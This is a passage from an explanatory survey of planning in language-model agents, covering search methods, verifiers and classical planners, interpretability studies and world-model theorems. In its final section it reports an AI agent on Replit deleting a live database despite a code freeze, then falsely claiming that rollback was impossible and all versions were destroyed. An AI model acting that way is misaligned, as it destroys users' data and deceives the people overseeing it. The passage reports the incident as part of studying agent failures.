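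Search picks the call with the highest score, so it tends to select bad calls that the simulator mistakenly rates highly. If four bad calls each have an independent 10% chance of appearing to finish the job, at least one will appear to do so 34% of the time. Errors also build up with depth. A simulator that predicts 95% of single steps correctly will predict a ten-step future correctly about 60% of the time.

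Holt and colleagues usually searched three steps deep with up to four actions at each point. Choosing one real action this way can take 84 simulated steps, 21 requests for proposed actions and 64 value estimates, although the program avoids some of this work by reusing stored answers.

### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known method of this type is Tree of Thoughts, from 2023. The model writes several possible next thoughts instead of one and judges how promising each looks. The program continues from the best one and can return to an earlier branch if the current one goes badly. A model writing a single chain of reasoning may also reconsider, but in Tree of Thoughts the program makes it compare alternatives.

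Unlike breadth-first search, a search over the calls a model suggests is incomplete. It can't try a call the model never suggests, and the program may drop the right branch early because it looks unpromising. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the goal is impossible.

Looking ahead also takes a lot of computation. Holt and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts on a text version of Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal and loses if it steps into a hole. The agent learns where it is and what it is standing on, but can't see the holes in advance. Increasing the search depth from one to five raised token use from about 515 to 4,945 per action. The score barely changed, from −52 to −51, and an agent acting at random scored −32 in the same comparison.

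The game is a harsh test of search because the holes are invisible and the model can't find them by thinking. This version of Tree of Thoughts also kept no record of earlier falls. The result shows that search can't replace missing information, but it is weak evidence about search in a world the model can predict.

### Giving the simulator better facts

Holt and colleagues' own agent, LWM-Planner, tries to supply the missing information. After each episode, the model extracts short facts from it, such as "(1,0) is a hole". The program replays the episode in simulation with each new fact and keeps the fact only if the predictions improve. The model then has the kept facts whenever it proposes, simulates or evaluates an action. In one recorded run, the agent fell into holes in its first four episodes and then crossed the grid in the minimum six steps.

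They also tested a ReAct agent that collected facts but did no search, which helps separate the two contributions.

| Agent | Frozen Lake, total reward | ALFWorld, total reward | ALFWorld tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −265.2 | 5.0 | 100% |
| ReAct with facts | 20.2 | 8.5 | 98.5% |
| Facts and search | 31.8 | 10.4 | 91.8% |

*Total reward over 300 steps. An agent that finishes quickly can start again and earn more.*

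Facts accounted for nearly all of the improvement on Frozen Lake. Search may have helped too, but the margins of error were about 20 points for the full agent and 12 for the version without search. The most thorough search setting, which looked three steps ahead and considered four actions at each step, was best in only two of the five environments where the researchers varied these numbers. On ALFWorld, the full agent used about 828,000 tokens, compared with 74,000 for ReAct with facts and 36,000 for plain ReAct.

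Plain ReAct eventually solved every ALFWorld task, as expected in a game without irreversible actions. Look-ahead mostly saved steps. In the three tasks studied most closely, the full agent needed about 8 steps per success and ReAct about 25. On Frozen Lake, the agent also learned where the holes were by falling into them and starting again. An agent working on a company's only server can't learn by failing and restarting.

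### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that reasoning step by step is a different activity from planning, and that better reasoning won't turn it into planning. They model a reasoning agent as greedy, meaning that it scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score.

They prove that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose its scores favour action a over action b. We can build an environment in which nothing after a earns any reward, while b leads to a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets zero, however large M is. Beam search, which keeps the few best-scoring paths instead of one, fails in the same way if enough wrong paths score well to fill every place. An agent that looks even one step ahead with a correct simulator solves some environments in which every greedy agent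 of this type gets zero.

The proofs are sound, but they depend on what the scores measure. If a score reflected everything that would follow from an action, choosing the action with the highest score would be optimal. The argument applies to a language model only if, in its reasoning, the model judges the next call by how plausible it looks. A model that writes "deleting now would make the check impossible" has taken a later consequence into account. The same construction makes look-ahead of any fixed depth fail if the reward lies one step beyond that depth.

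Wang and colleagues tested how models behave in practice using knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which a film might link to its director and the director to a birthplace. The agent follows links from something named in a question until it reaches the answer. The researchers made sure a route to the answer existed and kept the models and agent software the same while changing the rule for choosing links.

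FLARE simulates paths up to three links long and uses a model to score them against each other. FLARE then passes the scores back to the first link of each path, follows the first link with the best score and searches again from the new position. Its developers also built traps, which are links that look good at first but lead away from the answer.

| Method | Accuracy on complex questions | Chose a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
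|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Shallow look-ahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

*Accuracy is the average over four models and two agent frameworks on one dataset. The other columns combine datasets.*

When the researchers forced the first step to be correct, the methods they compared did equally well, and when they forced the agent into a trap, all of them failed. This is good evidence that the first choice mattered most. The trap rates are less informative, since the researchers defined a trap as a link that step-by-step scoring favours. In a comparison with earlier methods on the same dataset, which included some figures from other studies, Tree of Thoughts scored 64.3% and a single chain of thought 38.8%.

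Look-ahead is unusually easy in a knowledge graph because following a link doesn't change the graph. A program can therefore explore the real graph without relying on a model's guesses about it. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models, none of which is one of the reasoning models that now write long plans offline.

One result in the study counts against its title. On ALFWorld, ReAct solved 61.3% of tasks, and ReAct with FLARE's explicit search solved 77.8%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting did about as well, solving 77.4% without a search program. Wang and colleagues credit this agent with partial look-ahead. It may have compared possible futures in its written reasoning, or training may have given it good habits for this particular game. The success rate doesn't show which.

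### Writing the whole plan for a task that only reads

A less compute-intensive way to make a model think beyond its next call is to ask for all the calls at once. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared this with the usual loop on 3,044 questions about databases and Wikipedia. One agent chose one call at a time, reading each result before choosing the next. The other wrote a complete list of calls for a program to execute, and replanned the remaining steps only if a call failed.

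A plan can refer to results that the model doesn't have yet. Suppose the question is whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. Without knowing that the parent is Meta, the model can plan to look up the parent, then look up that company's number of employees and compare it with Google's.

Both agents had the same tools and worked examples. The researchers ran each of four models three times on five sets of questions. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two agents' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points.

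| Exceptions | Full plan | One call at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash on GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash on GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 235B on combined HotpotQA questions | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Full plans were therefore not more accurate in general, but they typically needed only a third to a half as many input tokens as the step-by-step agent, which has to resend the tool descriptions and the growing history to the model before every call.

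Gemini's large gaps seem to come from repeated calls. When it worked one call at a time, it repeated an identical call on 29% of the GrailQA questions and 36% of the GraphQ questions, often right after that call had failed. When it wrote full plans, it did so on less than 2% of the questions in either set. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write the rest of the plan leads the model to revise its overall approach. In one of their examples, the step-by-step agent kept searching for the same film director's occupations, while the full-plan agent moved on to the other director in the question and reworded its searches.

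Several features of these tasks favour planning in advance. The question largely determines which calls the agent needs, and the data don't change while it works. Every call only reads data, so a wrong one is wasted but does no damage. A failed call is easy to notice because it returns nothing valid. In the main tests, the tools also corrected slightly wrong names. Without these corrections, or with a weaker search tool, both methods usually lost similar amounts of accuracy, though Gemini lost more when it worked step by step.

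A database migration lacks some of these features. Suppose `copy` stops halfway without reporting an error. An agent that replans only after errors is then safe only if its list already contains `check` and the program treats a mismatch as a failure. Otani and colleagues accept that choosing one call at a time may be better when the agent has to explore or the environment is very uncertain.

The full-plan agent does roughly what was missing from the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o wrote valid plans offline but did much worse when it chose calls one at a time. The agent also resembles FF-Replan, except that a model can write a good list of calls without having considered any other list. These results are therefore evidence about how the agent behaves, but they don't establish whether it passes the process test.

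### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The most direct evidence of look-ahead inside a network comes from studying models as they write poetry. Researchers can find patterns in a model's activations, called features, that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They can then weaken or strengthen a feature while the model is running to see what changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it wrote rhyming poetry. Given a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for possible rhyming words were active before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the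 end.

The researchers then altered these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a further test, reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, they suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound itself, and the line ended in "jaguar". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

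These interventions matter because a feature could be active without having any effect. Here, changing the feature changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The model had something like a goal and chose steps that suited it.

This still falls short of planning actions. Both "rabbit" and "habit" were available as endings, but the experiment doesn't show that the model worked out what line each would lead to before choosing one. A poem also has no preconditions or dead ends, and the model alone determines the next word. The equivalent finding for the database job would be a feature for "original gone, copy unchecked" that became active while the model was choosing between `check` and `delete`. Removing that feature would make the model delete too early. The probe by Huang and colleagues did concern actions, but it found little information about the global questions.

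Anthropic reports that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that people need several hours to understand the result for a few dozen words. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of words.

### How common is internal planning?

Later researchers looked for the same effect in models with public weights. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model forms a representation of a later word, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. The study requires evidence of both. It tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by steering them, which means adding a vector to their activations, and could alter both kinds of planning in all of them.

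Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, got a more limited result with rhyming couplets. In all three model families they studied, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. The information was clearer in larger models. But when the researchers swapped activations between prompts, they found that only Gemma 3 27B relied on it.

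The two results may be compatible. Steering shows that a model can write towards a word if somebody pushes it to. Swapping activations comes closer to testing whether it does so on its own. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* found a similar difference. Some models planned in simple cases, where a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a" just before that word. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering brought out some planning, and more in larger models.

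Distance seems to limit lookahead in general. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of random samples, and their activations partly predicted upcoming tokens, but much less well for tokens further ahead. The predictions improved as a model's own output accumulated in the context, which suggests that the earlier output helped determine what came next.

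Looking only a few words ahead internally may not limit an agent much if it can write its reasoning down. Each written step becomes input for the next, so the model could still compare two long sequences of tool calls in writing. These experiments can't show whether agents do this, because they cover only single lines and short answers.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

To look ahead, an agent must be able to predict what its actions will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. A world model here is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

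Their goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and the depth n of a goal is the greatest number of subgoals it requires in order. The agent must reach every goal up to that depth with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe which actions it chooses for different goals can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

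√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most about 0.06. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.08. The bound falls as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough goals.

The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices. Suppose `copy` produces a complete copy 80% of the time, and we can restore the starting state after every attempt. We give the agent a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: press button A and then make 100 copies of which at most k are complete, or press button B and then make 100 copies of which more than k are complete. A perfect agent presses the button that is more likely to lead to success. When k is 50, it presses B, and when k is 95, it presses A. It switches from B to A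 at k = 80, so we can infer the 80% probability without asking the agent for it.

An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model, according to a second theorem in the paper, and no procedure can recover anything about the transition probabilities from that agent's choices. This fits the distinction between reacting and planning, but applying either theorem to a language-model agent requires checking whether the theorem's assumptions hold for that agent.

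| Assumption | Does a tool-calling agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states | Plausibly, though the number may be enormous |
| Its rules don't change over time | Often not, since other people update the tools and servers |
| The agent observes the full state | Usually not; it sees the results of its calls |
| It always makes the same choice in the same situation | Not if it samples its words at random |
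| Every state is reachable from every other | No, if any action is irreversible |
| It does well on every goal the proof uses | Unknown; the goals are unlike ordinary tasks |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these obstacles by proving a similar theorem for agents that choose at random and for agents that see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the real state of the world, because an agent can be optimal for goals about its observations alone without knowing the underlying world. In a tool-calling job, the goal would have to be a complete copy on the server rather than a message that the copy is complete.

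Both theorems still assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other. The proofs depend on the agent returning to the same state and trying the same action many times. Without a backup, an agent can delete the original only once, so no agent can achieve a goal that requires deleting it a hundred times. The theorems therefore don't apply to environments with irreversible actions, where an agent most needs to know the consequences in advance.

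The requirement that an agent do well on every goal is also strict, though perhaps less so in practice. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely on some goals, which made the guarantee useless. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error. This doesn't show that the same would work for a language model with access to a company's servers.

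Even where all the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent passes the process test. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the proof may require little planning. With no time limit and every state within reach, an agent can press the right button and then move at random, because it will eventually return to the right state as often as it needs to. A table like Schoppers's universal plan, listing the best action for every situation and every goal, would also meet the theorem's conditions. Somebody could extract an accurate world model from it, even though an agent using the table would only look up entries.

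## Adding a verifier or a classical planner

Developers who don't trust a model to look ahead can hand part of the planning to another program. A verifier checks plans that the model proposes, while a classical planner produces the plan. Either can prevent many of the failures described so far if someone has written a formal description of the task. Both also make the main question harder to answer, because a system may plan well even if the language model inside it can't.

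### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a division of labour called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates candidate plans and other programs, called critics, test them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a version of it in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*.

1. A program turns the task into a prompt, with examples of the required format.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
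3. A format critic checks that the other programs can read the plan.
4. If they can, further critics test it, each against one type of constraint.
5. If any critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, together with the task and the failed plan.
6. The model proposes another plan. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan or the model has used up its attempts, usually ten.

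For a task written in PDDL, VAL can serve as the critic. If the model proposes `copy`, `delete`, `check` for the database job, VAL reports that the third step fails because the original is missing. The model can then move `check` before `delete`. No tool has run yet, so the mistake wastes only tokens. In an ordinary agent loop, the same mistake would have deleted the original and left only an unchecked copy.

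If the critics are sound, the system never returns an invalid plan, but this guarantee covers only what the critics test. One of the four benchmarks in the study asks for a plan to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Its critic checks only that each meeting is feasible, so a plan could pass and still leave out a friend.

The framework doesn't guarantee that the system will find a plan, because the model may never propose a valid one. The loop also runs out of attempts when the task has no solution, so we can't tell from a failed run whether a solution exists.

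| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Ordering visits to several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a free time in several calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

*Percentage of tasks solved in the study by Gundawar and colleagues.*

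The critics in this study were the benchmarks' own grading programs, so the models could revise each answer up to nine times using feedback from the program that graded them. That is a fair test of the framework, which assumes that such a checker exists, but the gains don't show that the models became better at planning. The loop also helped little where the models rarely proposed anything close to a solution. With it, GPT-4o solved six of the 200 tasks with ten cities to visit, up from none, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 15, up from eight.

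Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar pattern in classical domains. With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of Logistics tasks, but only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks. VAL checks plans equally well in all three domains, so the difference must come from the plans the model proposes. Better models therefore make the loop more useful, and *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports that adding a verifier improved even o1's results.

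### Models that check their own plans

A developer without a verifier might ask the model to check its own work, since checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati's group doubted that this difference would help a language model, because a system that retrieves answers is not necessarily better at the easier task.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using 100 tasks in each of four domains. Two of the domains aren't planning domains. In Game of 24, the model must write an arithmetic expression equal to 24, and in graph colouring, it must give connected points different colours.

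| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier names the first error | Sound verifier, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

*Percentage of tasks solved. The last column allows 15 attempts.*

GPT-4 did worse in three domains when it checked its own answers. When tested separately as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. A loop with such a checker throws away good answers and often ends with a bad one. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the valid plans and accepted 19% of the invalid ones.

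In the last column, the model received no criticism and answered the same prompt repeatedly until the verifier accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the criticism matters little. The results for graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld support this, but those for Blocksworld don't. The model's success rate there was 87% when it was told the first error, compared with 68% for repetition and 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong.

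The Blocksworld results also show that the system is far from guaranteed to find a plan. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve almost every task within 15 attempts. It solved 68%, so there must have been many tasks for which it almost never proposed a valid plan.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from self-checking. Their prompt lists the preconditions and effects of every action and tells the model to step through the plan as VAL does, checking each action's preconditions and working out the next state. On Blocksworld with up to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% when five of its own critiques voted on each plan. With VAL as the checker, it reached 91.5%.

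Most of the improvement came from instructing the model to verify each action. On puzzles with up to seven blocks, self-checking raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%, but only to 57.5% when the prompt omitted that instruction. The earlier failures may therefore be due as much to how the researchers asked for a critique as to limits on what models can check. However, the most common remaining error was accepting an invalid plan. That is the most serious error for an agent about to run `delete`, and a sound verifier prevents it.

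Smaller models may need training to benefit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on 480 tasks from eight domains. Without extra training, it solved 32.9% with step-by-step reasoning and 34.8% when it also refined its own answers. The researchers then trained one version of the model to write plans and another to repair them. A program built on VAL found the faults and sorted them into three types:

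- **Missing support:** nothing in the plan provides a fact that a later step or the goal needs.
- **Incorrect ordering:** a step provides the fact, but too late.
- **Threatened support:** another step removes the fact before the plan uses it.

In the plan copy, delete, check, the fault is threatened support, because `delete` removes the original that `check` needs. Kambhampati thinks models can't detect this kind of interference between steps, and here a program detects it for them. Three rounds of repair raised the trained system's score from 81.7% to 90.8%. The training data included 3,000 tasks from each test domain, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in unfamiliar domains.

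There may also be limits on what a network can learn to check. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could learn to judge longer plans after training on short ones. They proved that it can in domains where every effect of an action always changes something. The network can then tell whether a fact is true by counting the actions that add it and those that remove it. They also proved that some other domains lie outside the class of problems on which transformers should generalise to longer plans.

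With the database tools, counting actions may not be enough to check a plan. The sequences "copy, copy, check" and "copy, check, copy" contain the same actions, but only the first ends with a checked copy, so a network has to determine which action came last. The theorems are about judging a whole plan directly, so a model that writes down each intermediate state, as in the experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, may avoid this difficulty.

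### Leaving the search to a planner

In a second approach, the model describes the task and a planner solves it. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a version in which language-model agents turn a plain-English description into PDDL, Fast Downward searches for a plan, and VAL checks the result. If either program reports an error, the agents revise the PDDL and try again, until VAL accepts a plan or the budget runs out.

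VAL checks the plan against the PDDL that the agents wrote, so it can't detect when they have described the wrong task. If they wrongly wrote that `copy` verifies its own output, VAL would accept a plan that runs `copy` and then `delete` with no check in between. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the programs' error messages to guide small repairs to the PDDL, but this mistake doesn't produce one.

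*PDDLCoder* (2026) adds a check for this problem. A separate agent, which cannot see the PDDL, compares the finished plan with the original English description. In a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, it can detect that a plan moves a ring from underneath another, and the main agent can then correct the PDDL. Because the checking agent is also a language model, it may miss the fault, so the guarantee no longer holds.

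### Writing a heuristic

The model can also help a planner search faster. Many planners decide which states to explore first by using a heuristic, a function that estimates how far each state is from the goal. In 2025 Corrêa and colleagues had language models write heuristics as Python programs. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) describes the prompt, which contains the PDDL domain, its smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics from two other domains, relevant planner code and a checklist.

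The 2026 follow-up adds a repair loop. When a heuristic fails on a training task, the model receives the state where it failed and the heuristic's values for that state and the states one action away. The model also receives its earlier attempts and their failures, so it can avoid repeating them.

In the database job, a simple heuristic might count how many of the three goal facts are still wrong. After `copy`, two are wrong, because the original still exists and nobody has checked the copy. Running either `check` or `delete` next leaves one wrong, so the heuristic rates a good move and a disastrous one equally. A model shown these values could add a rule that an unchecked copy without an original is infinitely far from the goal.

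A mistake in a heuristic does less harm than a mistake in a plan. The planner still considers only possible actions and tests whether it has reached the goal, so a bad estimate slows the search but can't make the planner accept an invalid plan. If the planner never discards a state because of the heuristic's estimate, it will also find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory, which LLM-Modulo can't guarantee. The model also has to write the program only once for each domain.

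### A planner that directs language-model agents

In the third arrangement, the planner chooses the steps and a language model carries them out. Daneshi and colleagues built a travel-booking demonstration of this. The planner, Fast Downward, uses a PDDL description that leaves out details like prices to make a high-level plan, such as a flight, a taxi and a hotel. For each step, an agent based on Gemma4-31B looks up the available options and books one. The agent has the budget, which the planner lacks, and information about how its booking supports later steps.

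A monitoring program checks the result of every booking. The system distinguishes two types of failure.

| Type | What happens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| I: execution failure | The agent books nothing, for example because it invents a booking or reasons past its token limit | Try the same step again |
| II: contradiction | The agent books something different from the planned item, perhaps because the planned one is too expensive | Keep the booking, update the PDDL and plan the remaining steps again |
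| II: impossible timing | The bookings are in the wrong order or overlap | Remove the last booking, keep the others and plan again |

The distinction is useful because retrying makes sense only if the plan is still good. After a contradiction, the agent has booked something, but the rest of the plan may no longer fit. If it books a flight to a different airport, for example, the planned taxi is useless. Fast Downward then searches for a new plan to reach the goal, much as FF-Replan did after an unexpected outcome.

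Another language-model agent updates the PDDL, so a mistake there could lead the planner to solve the wrong problem. The system also can't recover when no available option fits the remaining budget, because the researchers leave cancelling earlier bookings and choosing cheaper ones for future work. They report no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the parts can work together but not how reliably.

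### Tracking what the agent can't see

All these systems assume that the planner or verifier knows the current state. The *Belief-State Engine* is a program for tasks where the agent sees only part of it. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every call:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state s′ from the old belief b and the action a, where T is the probability of moving from state s to s′. The program then multiplies each prediction by Z, the probability of receiving observation o in that state. Finally, it rescales the results to add up to 1, as the sign ∝ indicates.

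Suppose 80% of copies are complete, and `check` reports a match for 99% of complete copies and 10% of incomplete ones. After one match, the probability that the copy is complete rises from 80% to 97.5%. A second, independent match raises it to 99.7%. After the first match, the agent can decide whether a 2.5% risk of losing data justifies another check.

The language model receives only these probabilities and chooses the next call. It doesn't see the transcript, because two transcripts that imply the same probabilities might otherwise lead it to different choices. The paper proves that the combination is a sound policy over beliefs, and links this to classical results on optimal decisions. The agent therefore doesn't need the transcript to choose optimally, though the model may still fail to do so.

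The system did better than six alternatives, including ReAct and a model that described its uncertainty in words, on a simulated network attack and a standard puzzle about a hidden tiger. But somebody has to supply T and Z, and any mistake in them affects every later belief. If `check` compares only the first half of each file, a second match adds no information, but the program would increase its confidence anyway. The model might have detected the problem if it still received the transcript.

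### If an agent calls a planner, does the agent plan?

One answer is to judge the whole system, including any verifier or planner. A company moving its database cares whether the data survive, not which component chose the order of the steps. We also normally say that a person planned a journey even if a route-finding program chose the roads.

The other answer judges the model. On this view, a model that passes a task to Fast Downward hasn't planned, just as someone who types a sum into a calculator hasn't done the arithmetic. Kambhampati and colleagues take this side, arguing that language models "can't plan" but can help a larger system plan. They extend the argument to ordinary agents. In their view, the simulators in ALFWorld and Minecraft act as verifiers that researchers often fail to acknowledge, so some of the success credited to the model belongs to the simulator.

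The three tests give different results for the two answers when a model writes the PDDL and a planner solves it.

| Test | Whole system | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: valid plans for new tasks | Passes if the PDDL is right and the planner finishes | Untested, because the planner wrote the plan |
| Process: comparing possible futures | Passes, because the planner searches through them | Untested, because describing a task requires no comparison |
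| Guarantee: soundness and completeness | Passes relative to the PDDL, if the planner has both properties | Fails, because the model may describe the wrong task |

In LLM-Modulo, the model writes every accepted plan itself, so it deserves more credit than a model that only writes PDDL. The model's own score on the behaviour test is still the one it gets without the verifier, and its successes don't settle the process test, because a valid guess may come from memory. The whole system passes the behaviour test to the extent that the model eventually proposes valid plans. It passes half of the guarantee test, because it is sound but not complete. It also works out the consequences of each plan before acting, though it tests plans one at a time and doesn't search for the best.

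In the travel system, the planner passes all three tests for the outline of the trip, but its guarantee doesn't cover the bookings. The booking agent may plan a little within its own step, for example by choosing a flight that allows time for the taxi ride.

Kambhampati distinguishes knowing about actions from assembling them into a plan. This suggests that when a model writes PDDL or a heuristic, it supplies the knowledge and the planner does the assembly. The model's contribution matters because Fast Downward can't process a request in English, but on this account it's only half of planning.

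Which answer is more useful depends on what we want to predict. The system's record predicts how it will do on similar tasks with the same tools, but the model's record is a better guide to what happens when the planner isn't available or the task is hard to formalise.

### When nobody has written a formal model

Most real tasks come without a PDDL description, so Bohnet and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume a perfect verifier for most planning tasks of interest. Kambhampati acknowledges part of the problem in his tutorial, noting that somebody has to write the simulators too. A company that moves its database only once may find it easier to supervise the agent than to formalise the job.

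Kambhampati and colleagues reply that people need to do this work only once for each domain. A language model can draft the actions, preconditions and effects, and an expert can correct them. VAL can then check any number of plans against the result. Doing this work makes sense for a company that moves databases every week, but less sense for an unusual request.

A model can also write the critics directly. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to write critics for their tasks and found that, after minor corrections, these worked as well as the benchmarks' own. But the prompts stated what each critic had to check, and in a real task, working that out may be the harder part.

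Verification can also be partial. Kambhampati and colleagues write that in NASA mission planning, human and automated critics each certify only that they have no objection to a plan from their own point of view. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to rely on many partial critics and to treat their agreement as verification. A plan can still fail for a reason that none of the critics checks.

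Some systems replace the missing model with something the agent has learned. *GAVEL* (2026) tests plans on the agent's own map of its surroundings, so the check is wrong if the map is wrong. If a plan tries to take an object from a closed container, the program adds steps to go to the container and open it, without consulting the language model. *GNNVerifier* (2026) trains a neural network to find faults in plans by showing it correct plans that the researchers deliberately damaged. The network may catch many mistakes, but it can't provide the guarantee of a sound verifier.

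A model that checks its own plans doesn't need a separate verifier, but it still needs a description of the domain's rules. Bohnet and colleagues included each domain's complete rules in the critique prompt, and leaving them out lowered the score on the larger Blocksworld puzzles by about five points. Blocksworld is so familiar that a model may have learned its rules in training, but a model can't check a plan against the rules of a company's private tools unless somebody has written them down.

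A developer can still prevent the worst mistakes without describing everything. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend validators that block impossible actions, since these were the agents' most frequent failure. Validators can also block actions that are possible but dangerous. For example, a program could refuse every call to `delete` unless `check` has reported a match since the last `copy`. This rule would remove the agent's two routes to a dead end, and the developer would need to know about only one irreversible action to write it. It wouldn't help the agent find a plan, and it would protect the data only as well as `check` detects bad copies.

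## What success on web, software and service tasks shows

Few of the jobs people give to agents come with a formal model, so researchers testing agents on realistic work usually check only the result, for example by running tests on the finished program or comparing a customer database with its correct state. Agents now score highly on many such tests. How much planning went into those scores depends partly on how many mistakes the tools let an agent undo.

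### What real tools let an agent undo

Mistakes in code are unusually easy to correct. Version control keeps earlier versions of every file, so an agent can reverse a bad edit, and it can run the tests repeatedly before anyone else uses the program. An agent has fewer chances to correct a mistake when it buys from a shop or changes a customer's account.

| Work | Easy to undo | Hard to undo | How the agent learns of a mistake |
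|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | A change to a file under version control | A command run on a live database without a backup | Compiler errors and failing tests |
| Shopping online | An item in the basket | A paid order that the shop won't refund | The order page, if the agent reads it |
| Serving customers | A wrong address on an account | A sent message, or a cancelled seat that somebody else has taken | Often a complaint, days later |
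| Moving objects with a robot | A tool on the wrong table | A collision | Sensor readings, which may be out of date |

A coding agent moves from the easy column to the hard one as soon as somebody gives it access to a live system.

Most benchmarks run in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the environment that the experimenters restore after each attempt. This protects real customers, but an agent still can't undo some mistakes within an attempt. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong booking at a simulated airline may have no tool to reinstate it.

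### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the AI agent of Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that he had frozen the project, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

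The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. According to his post, which LatestLY reproduced, it also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a news article quoted in the university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

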